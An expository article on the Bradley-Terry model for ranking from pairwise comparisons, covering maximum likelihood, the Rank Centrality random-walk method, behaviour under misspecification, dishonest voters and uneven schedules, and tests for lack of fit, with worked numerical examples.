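# Bradley-Terry rankings under model error and dishonest voters, and robust spectral alternatives

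## How pairwise votes become a ranking

A pairwise comparison records which of two items won or was preferred, as when one chess player beats another or a taster prefers one wine to another. People who could not rank twenty wines can usually choose between two, so rankings in many fields start from such votes. The Bradley-Terry model (BT) is the standard way to turn these votes into a score for each item, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses in sports, psychometrics, social choice and, more recently, the ranking of large language models, where each vote records which of two models gave the better reply to the same prompt.

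### From votes to scores

Suppose voters compare three items, A, B and C, thirty times per pair. Each row of the table shows how often one item beat the others.

| | beat A | beat B | beat C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

Dividing each entry by thirty gives the comparison matrix, whose entry for (i, j) is the share of votes in which i beats j. The shares are 0.67 for A against B, 0.80 for A against C, and 0.67 for B against C. The comparison graph joins two items whenever voters have compared them, regardless of the outcomes, and for this table it is a triangle. The items joined to i are its neighbours, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours that any item has. Both are 2 in the triangle. The schedule is the number of comparisons each pair receives, and it is balanced when every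 pair receives the same number.

With a balanced schedule, counting wins already gives a sensible order. Large collections of votes are rarely balanced, because most pairs never meet, and a plain count then rewards items that faced weak opponents. Correcting for the opposition takes some assumption about how strength produces wins. Under BT, each item i has a positive score w_i, and

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

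Scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce the table exactly: 4/6 of the votes for A over B, 4/5 for A over C, 2/3 for B over C. (Real votes would scatter around such figures.) The same model looks simpler in log-scores, θ_i = log w_i:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^–(θ_i – θ_j)),

so that the log-odds of i beating j are just θ_i – θ_j. Only ratios of scores matter. Doubling all of them changes no probability, and anyone who fits the model has to fix the scale by convention. Many authors make the scores sum to 1. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets their geometric mean to 1 instead, which turns each score into the odds of beating an average item. On that scale the example reads 2, 1 and 1/2.

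The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. As Fang and colleagues point out, a table of pairwise probabilities for n items has n(n – 1)/2 free entries, while BT has only n – 1 free parameters. For a hundred items, that is 4,950 against 99. Having so few parameters lets BT predict the results of pairs that nobody has compared, but it also gives the model many ways to be wrong.

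*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available, which is why the model is also called Bradley-Terry-Luce. A rival model that goes back to Louis Thurstone uses a Gaussian curve instead of BT's logistic one, and the two usually give very similar fits.

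### Maximum likelihood and the win-matching condition

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Write c_ij for the number of times i beat j, m_ij = c_ij + c_ji for the number of votes on the pair, and p_ij for the BT probability that i beats j. If the votes are independent, the log of their joint probability is, apart from a constant,

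ℓ(θ) = Σ c_ij log p_ij,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so that each pair contributes one term for its wins in each direction.

Now raise θ_i slightly and watch ℓ. Each vote that i won against j contributes 1 – p_ij to the slope, and each vote that i lost to j contributes –p_ij. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives, for every item i,

Σ_j c_ij = Σ_j m_ij p_ij.

The left side is the number of votes i won. The right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted scores, given how often it faced each opponent. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses scores that make each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, which Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion. For A in the example, the expected wins are 30 × 2/3 + 30 × 4/5 = 44, which is its total in the table.

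Once the schedule is fixed, the fit depends only on each item's total wins, so two very different tables can yield the same scores. If A beats B in all thirty votes, B beats C in all thirty, and C beats A by 16 to 14, the totals are again 44, 30 and 16. Maximum likelihood again returns scores in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, which give A an 80 per cent chance of beating C, although C won most of the votes between them. Hamilton and colleagues set out a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber that BT is the only model of its kind in which win totals carry all the information about strengths.

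No formula solves the condition directly, but simple iteration does. Zermelo's own procedure starts from any positive scores and repeatedly replaces w_i by

(wins of i) / Σ_j m_ij / (w_i + w_j),

where the whole sum stands in the denominator. At the solution the numbers stop moving: for A, 44 / (30/6 + 30/5) = 4. Newman regrouped the terms of the same equation into an iteration that reaches the identical answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. Since the log-likelihood is concave in the log-scores, there are no false peaks on which either procedure could stop. The whole exercise is a logistic regression in which each vote is one observation, so standard statistical software can run it as well.

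The fit requires a connected comparison graph. If chess players in one country have never played those in another, adding the same amount to every log-score in the first country leaves the probabilities of all observed games unchanged, so the two groups cannot be placed on one scale. Even when the graph is connected, if A wins every vote it takes part in, the likelihood keeps rising as its score w_A grows, so no finite score maximizes it. The exact requirement, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957, is that for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

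When the data don't meet this condition, analysts usually add a mild prior that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The prior Newman favours assumes that an item's probability of beating an average item is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to adding one win and one loss against an average opponent to each item's record.

The Elo system, which the chess federation FIDE and the football federation FIFA use, is the game-by-game version of this fit. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a fixed step times the predicted probability that the winner would lose. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe this update as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, based on the BT log-likelihood. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners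 and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only when the expected score is logistic, whereas Arpad Elo originally used a Gaussian one.

### Rank Centrality: scores from a random walk

Maximum likelihood finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. A spectral method computes scores or an order from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the comparisons. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives the general recipe, which is to find an ideal matrix whose eigenvectors contain the answer, estimate that matrix from data, and compute the eigenvectors of the estimate. For BT votes, the best-known spectral method is *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012), which uses a random walk that tends to step from losers to winners.

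1. For every compared pair, find the share of votes in which j beats i.
2. When the walk is at item i, let it step to neighbour j with probability equal to that share divided by d_max.
3. Let it stay at i with whatever probability is left over.
4. Score each item by the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

Since no item has more than d_max neighbours, the step probabilities out of an item never add up to more than 1. With w = (4, 2, 1) and d_max = 2, the walk steps from A to B with probability (2/6)/2 = 1/6, and the full set of probabilities is:

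| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/15 |

The long-run shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the BT scores scaled to sum to 1. If many walkers are spread over the items in those proportions, then at each step 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21 of them move from A to B, and 2/7 × 1/3 = 2/21 move from B to A. The flow between A and C is 2/35 each way, and between B and C it is 1/21 each way. The flows between each pair cancel, so the proportions don't change. This pairwise cancelling is called detailed balance. It holds under BT for any scores because the flow from i to j is proportional to w_i × w_j / (w_i + w_j), which stays the same when i and j are swapped. If the graph is connected and the walk sometimes stays put, no other set of proportions is stable.

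The walk must divide by the same d_max for every item. If it divided by each item's own number of neighbours, the balance would hold for shares proportional to w_i times that number, and items with many neighbours would look stronger than they are. Negahban and colleagues simulated such a variant, and its error did not vanish as the number of votes per pair grew.

The direction of the walk matters just as much. In the original paper, the walk moves from losers to winners, and Chen and colleagues and Fang and colleagues give the same direction. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) instead describes the matrix entry for a step from i to j as the share of votes in which i beats j. Taken literally, this description sends the walk from winners to losers, and the scores in the example would be 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, with the weakest item ranked first.

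The original paper applies Rank Centrality to two sports datasets. In the 2012 season of one-day international cricket, England and Scotland both won 60 per cent of their matches, but the method placed England third and Scotland twelfth of 16 teams because a win over a strong side counts for more than a win over a weak one. The 2002 NASCAR motor-racing season exposed a weakness in the method. Negahban and colleagues first had to drop four drivers who violated Ford's condition by finishing last in every race they entered. Rank Centrality then placed P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among the remaining 83, based on a single race each. Adding three imaginary wins to both sides of every compared pair moved them to eleventh and twelfth, behind drivers who had raced all season. Readers who see items with few comparisons near the top of a ranking have reason to check whether its makers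 applied a similar correction.

### Measuring how far off a ranking is

A researcher who knows the true scores, as in a simulation, can judge an estimate by its ranking or its scores. Kendall's tau compares the estimated and true rankings. It is the number of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, –1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Relative L2 error compares the scores. After both score vectors are scaled to sum to 1, it is the length of the difference between the estimated and true vectors, divided by the length of the true vector.

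For true scores of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, four possible estimates compare like this:

| Estimated scores of A, B, C (in sevenths) | Kendall's tau | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4, 1.4, 1.6 | 1/3 | 0.19 |
| 7/3, 7/3, 7/3 | 0 | 0.47 |

The second estimate has the right order, but its scores are further from the truth than those in the last row, which gives every item the same score regardless of the votes. The third estimate has much better scores but the wrong order, because B and C lie close together. The second estimate is good enough for a user who only wants to know who comes first. It is badly misleading for predicting how often A will beat B, since it implies ten wins in eleven when the truth is two in three.

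Accurate scores partly limit ordering errors. Negahban and colleagues defined an ordering error that weights each misordered pair by the squared gap between its true scores, and proved that this error, suitably scaled, never exceeds the relative L2 error of the estimated scores. A small score error therefore prevents mistakes between items whose true scores are far apart, although nearly equal items may still be misordered.

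### How accurate Rank Centrality is when every vote is honest

Let n items have a connected comparison graph, and let each compared pair receive k independent votes that follow BT. Negahban and colleagues proved that, with high probability, Rank Centrality then satisfies

relative L2 error ≤ C · b^(5/2) · (κ/ξ) · √( log n / (k d_max) ),

provided k is large enough. C is a constant. The score skew b is the largest ratio w_i/w_j between two items' scores, and κ = d_max/d_min measures how unevenly the comparison graph spreads its links. The spectral gap ξ measures how quickly a plain random walk on that graph forgets where it began; it is small when the graph consists of clusters with few links between them.

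If the skew and the shape of the graph stay fixed, the error is of order √(log n / (k d_max)). The product k d_max is the number of votes that involve the best-connected item, so quadrupling the votes per pair halves the bound. The bound depends on the number of items, n, only through its logarithm. On random comparison graphs, where every pair has the same chance of being compared, the same paper shows that no method can beat an error of order 1/√(kd), where d is the average number of neighbours. Rank Centrality's error on these graphs is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

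The rate is the useful part of this result, because the constants are far too loose for practice. In one simulation, Negahban and colleagues used 400 items with about 60 neighbours each, 32 votes per pair and a score skew of 10. For 400 items, their theorem for random graphs gives no guarantee unless C exceeds about 3, and its condition d ≥ 10C² log n then requires more than 560 neighbours per item, when only 399 are possible. Yet in the simulation, the error of Rank Centrality was almost the same as that of maximum likelihood and almost matched the Cramér-Rao bound, a theoretical floor for unbiased estimators. It also fell with k and d at the predicted rates. On honest BT votes, then, the two methods are about equally accurate.

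### Two ways the assumptions fail

These guarantees require the true probabilities to have BT form, but real probabilities may not. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The circular table above, in which A beats B, B beats C and C narrowly beats A, is another case. Maximum likelihood scores its items 4 : 2 : 1, while Rank Centrality scores them 11 : 4 : 4, tying B and C.

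The guarantees also require honest votes. Datar and colleagues study what happens when some voters are Byzantine, meaning they can know the data and the algorithm, collude with one another, and vote in any way. Collecting more votes fixes neither problem, because it reduces only random error. If a fifth of the voters always choose B over A, and the rest follow the scores in the example, A's share of the votes approaches 0.53 instead of 0.67 as k grows.

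## What the fitted ranking means when the model is wrong

Suppose every vote is honest and votes are plentiful, but the true probabilities do not have BT form. This misspecification is the usual situation, because a comparison matrix has far more free entries than BT has parameters. Maximum likelihood still returns a score for every item, and the output looks the same as it would if the model were correct.

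### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Write t_ij for the true probability that i beats j, and s_ij for the share of all votes that the schedule gives to that pair. As votes accumulate, the log-likelihood per vote approaches

Σ s_ij [ t_ij log p_ij + t_ji log p_ji ],

where the sum runs over pairs and p_ij is again the BT probability. This sum is largest when every p_ij equals t_ij, which no BT model can achieve under misspecification. A BT model falls short of that ceiling by

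Σ s_ij KL(t_ij, p_ij), with KL(t, p) = t log(t/p) + (1 – t) log((1 – t)/(1 – p)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals t and grows as p moves away from t. Scores that maximize the likelihood therefore minimize this weighted divergence, so in the limit the fit is the BT model closest to the truth, with each pair weighted by its share of the votes. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, describe the effect as a systematic pull towards the best transitive approximation.

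When BT is true, the weights s_ij don't affect the scores that the fit converges to, because the divergence is zero at the true scores whatever the weights. When the model is misspecified, those scores generally depend on the weights. If two organizers show the same items to the same public but compare the pairs in different proportions, their fitted scores will generally converge to different values, and their rankings may differ too.

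### Strong and weak transitivity

A fitted ranking can be called wrong only by comparison with a correct one. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives two conditions on the true win probabilities under which a correct ranking can be defined. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if they can be ordered so that a higher item beats a lower one at least half the time. Okahara and colleagues point out that the weak condition is the minimum needed for an overall order to agree with every pairwise majority.

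BT implies strong transitivity because an item's chance of beating any given opponent rises with its score, so the item with the higher score does better against everyone. Strong transitivity in turn implies weak transitivity. If item i ranks above item j, then i does at least as well as j against every opponent, including j itself. We count an item as beating itself half the time, so t_ij ≥ t_jj = 1/2.

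Strong transitivity does not imply BT, and weak transitivity does not imply strong transitivity. Suppose the higher-ranked of any two items always wins 60 per cent of the votes, a rule that Tang and colleagues use in some of their simulations. Strong transitivity holds, but BT fails with three or more items. If the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C, BT requires odds of 2.25 for A over C, but the true odds are 1.5. Now suppose instead that A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.9. Weak transitivity holds, because the majorities give the order A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails, because B does far better than A against C.

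### What a balanced schedule guarantees

Let every pair receive the same number of votes. The shares s_ij then cancel from the win-matching condition, and in the limit every item i satisfies

Σ t_ij = Σ σ(θ_i – θ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^–x)

and both sums run over all opponents j. Now add 1/2 to each side, as if every item also played itself. The right side becomes F(θ_i), where

F(x) = σ(x – θ_1) + σ(x – θ_2) + … + σ(x – θ_n).

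This function is the same for every item and increases strictly with x, so one item has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Tang and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2 without assuming that BT is true.

The formal version of the theorem covers somewhat more than balanced schedules. It requires only that the chance of i meeting j be proportional to q_i × q_j, where q_i is the popularity of item i, so popular items may play more often than obscure ones. Each item then draws its opponents from the same mix, and the win rate in the theorem weights opponents by their popularity.

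*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of websites where users vote on pairs of chatbot replies, proves that the result also holds for the vote counts in a finite dataset. With a balanced schedule, the BT ranking is the same as ranking by number of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Anyone who needs only the order can therefore count wins instead of fitting the model. Hays and colleagues warn that the equivalence may fail when some pairs receive more votes than others.

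Strong transitivity now guarantees the right order. A better item does at least as well as a worse one against each opponent, so its average win rate cannot be lower, and neither can its fitted score. The fitted probabilities may still be wrong.

Rank Centrality does not rank by average win rate, as its scores for the circular table showed, but under these conditions it also gets the order right. In the long run, the flow of walkers into an item equals the flow out of it. With a balanced schedule, this makes the score π_i of item i equal to

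Σ_k π_k t_ik / Σ_k t_ki,

where both sums include the item itself with t_ii = 1/2. If i stands above j in a strongly transitive order, every t_ik is at least as large as t_jk. The numerator for i is therefore no smaller than the numerator for j, its denominator is no larger, and π_i ≥ π_j.

Without strong transitivity, the order can depend on how "closest" is defined. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different projection onto BT, choosing the scores whose differences best fit the pairwise log-odds by least squares, with equal weight on all pairs. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.55, A beats C with 0.99, and B beats C with 0.90. Under a balanced schedule, maximum likelihood ranks B just above A, because B's win probabilities sum to 1.45 and A's to 1.44. Least squares on the log-odds ranks A first and predicts that A beats B 66 per cent of the time, because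 A's advantage over B against C is only 0.09 in probability but 2.4 in log-odds (4.6 against 2.2).

### Why weak transitivity is not enough

Return to the example in which A narrowly beats both rivals and B crushes C. The average win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.695 for B and 0.295 for C, so by the theorem the fit ranks B first. Solving the win-matching condition gives these probabilities:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
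|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| A beats C | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| B beats C | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Each item's fitted wins add up to its true total, such as 1.02 for A, even though all three fitted probabilities are off by 14 points. Rank Centrality also ranks B first, with scores of 0.50 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.15 for C.

The example also satisfies moderate transitivity, a condition between the weak and strong forms, so assuming it would not have helped. Under Okahara and colleagues' definition, if i beats j and j beats k, each with probability at least 0.5, then i must beat k with at least the smaller of those two probabilities. In the example, A beats C with probability 0.51, which is the smaller of 0.51 and 0.90.

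Whether it is a mistake to rank B first depends on what the ranking is for. A publisher choosing between two book covers wants the one most readers prefer, which is A. A league that rewards results against the whole field would rank B first. In both cases, the prediction that B beats A 63 per cent of the time is false. The order of A and B also depends on what else is being ranked. If C, which finished last, is removed, the fit ranks A above B, because B's whole advantage came from its votes against C.

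Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the BT fit can rank one option above another that has a higher average value to the voters, even when the majority prefers the higher-average option in every pair.

### How an uneven schedule reverses a ranking

The proof for balanced schedules works because the same function F applies to every item. When the schedule is uneven, each item has its own function, built from the opponents it met, and even strong transitivity no longer guarantees the correct order. A four-item example shows this. Each row gives an item's true probability of beating each of the others, and the last column gives its average win rate in a round robin, where every pair meets equally often.

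| | beats A | beats B | beats C | beats D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.683 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 0.467 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.200 |

With 1/2 in the empty cells, each entry is at least as large as the one below it, so the matrix is strongly transitive in the order A, B, C, D.

Now let voters compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The comparison graph is a chain, A – C – D – B, and BT can match all three observed probabilities exactly:

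- θ_A – θ_C = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5
- θ_C – θ_D = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5
- θ_B – θ_D = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9

The first two lines give θ_A – θ_D = log 2.25, and subtracting this from the third gives θ_B – θ_A = log 4. The fit ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 45 per cent. The error comes from the inferred result of A against D. Odds of 2.25 mean that A beats D 69 per cent of the time, but A would really win 90 per cent. B's heavy wins over D raise its fitted score, while A gets no such increase because it is never compared with D.

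The model reproduces every observed probability, so no test of fit on these votes can detect the problem. More votes will not help either, since they only tighten the estimate around log 4.

Direct votes on A and B correct the ranking only if there are enough of them. Suppose the organizers give that pair as many votes as each of the other three compared pairs. Every item now has two opponents and the same number of votes. The fit still ranks B first and predicts that it beats A 52 per cent of the time, although A wins 55 per cent of their direct votes. A overtakes B only when their pair receives about 1.6 times as many votes as each of the others. A schedule is balanced only if all six pairs receive the same number of votes; equal numbers per item, or per compared pair, are not enough.

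A round robin restores the order A, B, C, D, and the fit then predicts that A beats B 53 per cent of the time. Some of its other predictions are still poor. For example, it predicts that C beats D 72 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 60 per cent. Okahara and colleagues point out that, for win-loss data in general, a complete and balanced design does not remove the distortion caused by a misspecified model.

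Rank Centrality gives the same wrong order on the chain. On a comparison graph without loops, the long-run flow of walkers across each link must be equal in both directions, or walkers would pile up on one side. In the walk of Negahban and colleagues, the flow from A to C is proportional to 0.4 π_A and the flow back to 0.6 π_C, so π_A/π_C = 1.5. The other two links give π_C/π_D = 1.5 and π_B/π_D = 9. The scores of B, A, C and D are therefore in the ratio 9 : 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, the same as in the BT fit, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the order is right.

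Standard error bars don't reveal the mistake either. Tang and colleagues built a strongly transitive example with five players in which the second-best player beats the third-best 60 per cent of the time. The schedule again forms a chain, and with unlimited data the fitted log-scores are 0.89 for the second-best player and 4.60 for the third-best. These scores imply that the third-best player would win about 98 per cent of games between the two. The researchers then simulated 10,000 games and bootstrapped the fit by refitting the model to 100 random resamples of them. The 5th to 95th percentile intervals were 0.72 to 1.17 for the second-best player and 4.18 to 4.68 for the third-best. These intervals measure how much the fit would vary with another sample of votes on the same schedule, and they leave out the error caused by the schedule.

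Uneven schedules are normal, although chains are an extreme case. Tang and colleagues measured how strongly the ratings of paired opponents were correlated in eight datasets, all of which also failed their tests of the BT model. The correlation was positive in seven, including online Scrabble (0.57), chess (0.40) and a dataset of votes on language models (0.37). The exception was the card game Hearthstone, at –0.07. Strong players mostly meet other strong players, which makes for better games but means that comparisons between players far apart in the table have to be inferred.

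### Why results near certainty carry so much weight

In the four-item example, the lopsided result of B against D caused most of the harm. Such results have unusual leverage even when the BT model is true. If nobody has compared i with j, but both have been compared with k, the model estimates the odds that i beats j by multiplying the odds that i beats k by the odds that k beats j, or equivalently by adding the log-odds.

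Suppose two strong chess players, i and j, have each played only a beginner, k, and each won 99 per cent of their games. Then p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.01, so the odds of i beating j are 99 × 1/99 = 1, and p_ij is 0.50. If i had won 98 per cent instead, the odds would be 49 × 1/99 and p_ij would be 0.33, so a change of one percentage point in i's results against the beginner lowers p_ij by 17 points.

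The rate of amplification is the derivative

∂p_ij / ∂p_ik = p_ij (1 – p_ij) / [ p_ik (1 – p_ik) ],

which at the starting values is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and work out where the rate exceeds a given level M. For M above 1, this happens only when the two results are lopsided in opposite directions, as when both players crush the beginner or both lose to a grandmaster. If i beats k and k beats j, each with probability 0.99, lowering the first to 0.98 moves p_ij only from 0.9999 to 0.9998.

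Their worked example starts from p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02. They let two models learn p_ik with one per cent errors in opposite directions, giving 0.9999 and 0.9801. They report predictions for p_ij of about 0.96 and 0.50. The second figure is right, but their formula gives 0.995 for the first, so the difference between the predictions is larger than they state.

How often this matters depends on the items. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that amplification exceeds 2 for about 7 per cent of all combinations of p_ik and p_kj, and exceeds 10 for about 0.3 per cent. The problem would be rare if all combinations were equally likely, but a ranking that links its strongest items through much weaker ones will routinely produce combinations with high amplification.

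The same leverage also magnifies random error. If i and j each play 1,000 games against the beginner, with true win rates of 99 per cent, the estimate of p_ij is typically off by about 11 percentage points. If the common opponent were their equal, the same number of games would give an error of about 2 points. Votes between items of similar strength help more in ordering those items than lopsided votes against a common opponent.

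Xu and Kankanhalli also tested for the effect in language models, which developers often train on pairwise preferences with methods derived from BT. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In the training data, the first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of their comparisons. The second animal's win rate against the third varied between datasets from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preference between the first and third swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of these jumps fell outside the region where the formula predicts sensitivity, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's prior biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore only loosely supports the formula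 as a description of language models, although for a BT ranking the formula follows from simple algebra and needs no experiment.

### Pooling voters who disagree

The BT model can be misspecified even if every voter follows it. Suppose the voters form groups that score the items differently. The pooled probability that i beats j is then the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. Fang and colleagues call this model a BT mixture. The pooled probabilities generally don't fit a BT model with any single set of scores.

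Suppose half the voters have scores of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent among the three. Across all voters, A beats B with probability (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625, and B beats C with the same probability. Under BT, A would then have to beat C with probability 0.735, but the actual probability is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70. This failure is mild, and the order is still A, B, C.

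Other mixtures leave no consistent order in the pooled votes. For example, voters might fall into three equal groups. The first gives A, B and C scores of 100, 10 and 1, the second gives those scores to B, C and A, and the third to C, A and B. Every voter has a clear ranking, yet in the pool A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.61. Each item wins half its votes overall, so a BT fit on a balanced schedule gives all three equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A reader who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the voters were indifferent.

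Small changes to BT will not let it represent such a cycle. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can express intransitive preferences. Concavity guarantees that any local maximum of the BT likelihood is also a global maximum, so a parametric model that allows cycles loses this guarantee.

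Disagreement among voters can also produce a clear majority order that the fitted ranking contradicts. Suppose 60 per cent of voters rank the items A, B, C, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and all vote exactly that way. A is the first choice of most voters and beats each rival with 60 per cent of the votes. But B beats C unanimously, so B's average win rate is 0.7 against A's 0.6, and the fit ranks B first if every pair is compared equally often.

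Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the voter's identity as hidden context, something that affects the votes but that the model never sees. They prove that a BT fit to pooled votes on uniformly sampled pairs ranks options by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. This ranking sometimes matches the order of average value to the voters. It does so, for example, when individual values vary around each option's average independently and with the same distribution for every option, under a mild restriction on the distribution's shape.

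The two orders can differ when a minority cares a great deal. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out federal grants for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Pairwise votes record which answer each person preferred but not how much the choice mattered. The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average value from such votes, however many there are.

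Ranking by Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the 60–40 example, suppose the minority's honest ranking was B, A, C. If they voted honestly, every voter would rank A above C, and the average win rates would be 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. By falsely ranking A last, they put B first.

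## Testing whether the votes fit the model, and what to use if they do not

Misfit can't be detected from the fitted scores alone, so we have to test the votes themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each item beating the next sum to zero around any closed loop of items. A simple check is whether the log-odds estimated from the votes also sum to zero, within sampling error.

### The triangle check

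Write M_ij for the log-odds that i beats j, which is log(t_ij / t_ji). Under BT, M_ij = θ_i – θ_j, so around any triangle of items

M_ij + M_jk + M_ki = 0,

because each log-score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The four-item example from the previous section fails this check. A beats C and C beats D with probability 0.60 each, and A beats D with probability 0.90. The sum around the triangle A, C, D is log 1.5 + log 1.5 – log 9 = –1.386.

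The sum also indicates the kind of violation. Suppose i usually beats j and j usually beats k, and let S be the triangle sum taken in that order, so that M_ik = M_ij + M_jk − S. Okahara and colleagues use this to derive a threshold for each kind of transitivity. Strong transitivity holds in the triangle as long as S is no larger than the smaller of M_ij and M_jk. The majorities form a cycle only if S exceeds M_ij + M_jk.

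A sum of –1.386 is below both thresholds, so the triangle A, C, D contains no cycle. It departs from BT because the strongest item beats the weakest more often than BT predicts. The earlier example of three voter groups has a sum of almost the same size, 1.33, but this is above its cycle threshold of 0.89. That triangle does contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.61.

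With real votes, the sum also contains random error. If each pair in the triangle A, C, D receives k votes, the standard error of the estimated sum is about √(19.4/k). With forty votes per pair, a sum of –1.386 is only two standard errors from zero. A hundred items form 161,700 triangles, and some will have sums far from zero by chance, so an analyst needs one test for the whole table.

### Splitting the matrix into scores and cycles

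Combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that studies flows on networks, gives a way to combine all the triangles. It splits any complete table of log-odds into a score-difference part, which BT can represent, and a cyclic part, which it cannot. To find the first part, give each item a score equal to its average log-odds against all items, counting zero against itself, and take differences. The cyclic part is whatever remains. In the four-item example, the scores are 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B, –0.10 for C and –1.20 for D, and the split looks like this:

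| Pair | Log-odds | Score-difference part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A over C | 0.41 | 0.80 | –0.40 |
| A over D | 2.20 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| B over C | 0.41 | 0.70 | –0.30 |
| B over D | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| C over D | 0.41 | 1.10 | –0.69 |

Each item's entries in the cyclic part sum to zero. C, for example, does better against A and B than the scores imply, by 0.40 and 0.30, and worse against D, by 0.69. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 9.21 and 0.98, add up to that of the log-odds, 10.19. The cyclic part accounts for about 10 per cent of this total.

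The name "cyclic part" is misleading, because a nonzero cyclic part does not always mean an actual cycle of winners. This matrix has one, yet it is strongly transitive in the order A, B, C, D. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that cycles appear only when the cyclic part outweighs the score differences. In the three-group example, the score differences are all zero and the whole table is cyclic.

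The split also depends on the scale. BT scores of 4, 2 and 1 have no cyclic part in log-odds, but measuring the same probabilities as distances from one half gives a triangle sum of 0.17 + 0.17 − 0.30, or about 0.03. An analyst who uses these distances instead of log-odds can find apparent cycles in data that fit BT perfectly.

### Lack-of-fit tests

Singh and Davidov test the whole table at once. They designed their method for numerical outcomes, such as the points margin in a basketball game. The hypothesis is that the expected margin equals a difference of scores, μ_i – μ_j. The test has three steps.

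1. Fit the scores by least squares.
2. For each compared pair, subtract the fitted difference from the average observed margin.
3. Square these residuals, multiply each by the number of comparisons m_ij, and add them up.

If the hypothesis is true and the noise is normal, the total behaves like a weighted sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of terms is the number of compared pairs minus (n – 1), where n is the number of items. The analyst simulates this distribution and rejects the hypothesis if the observed total falls in its top 5 per cent.

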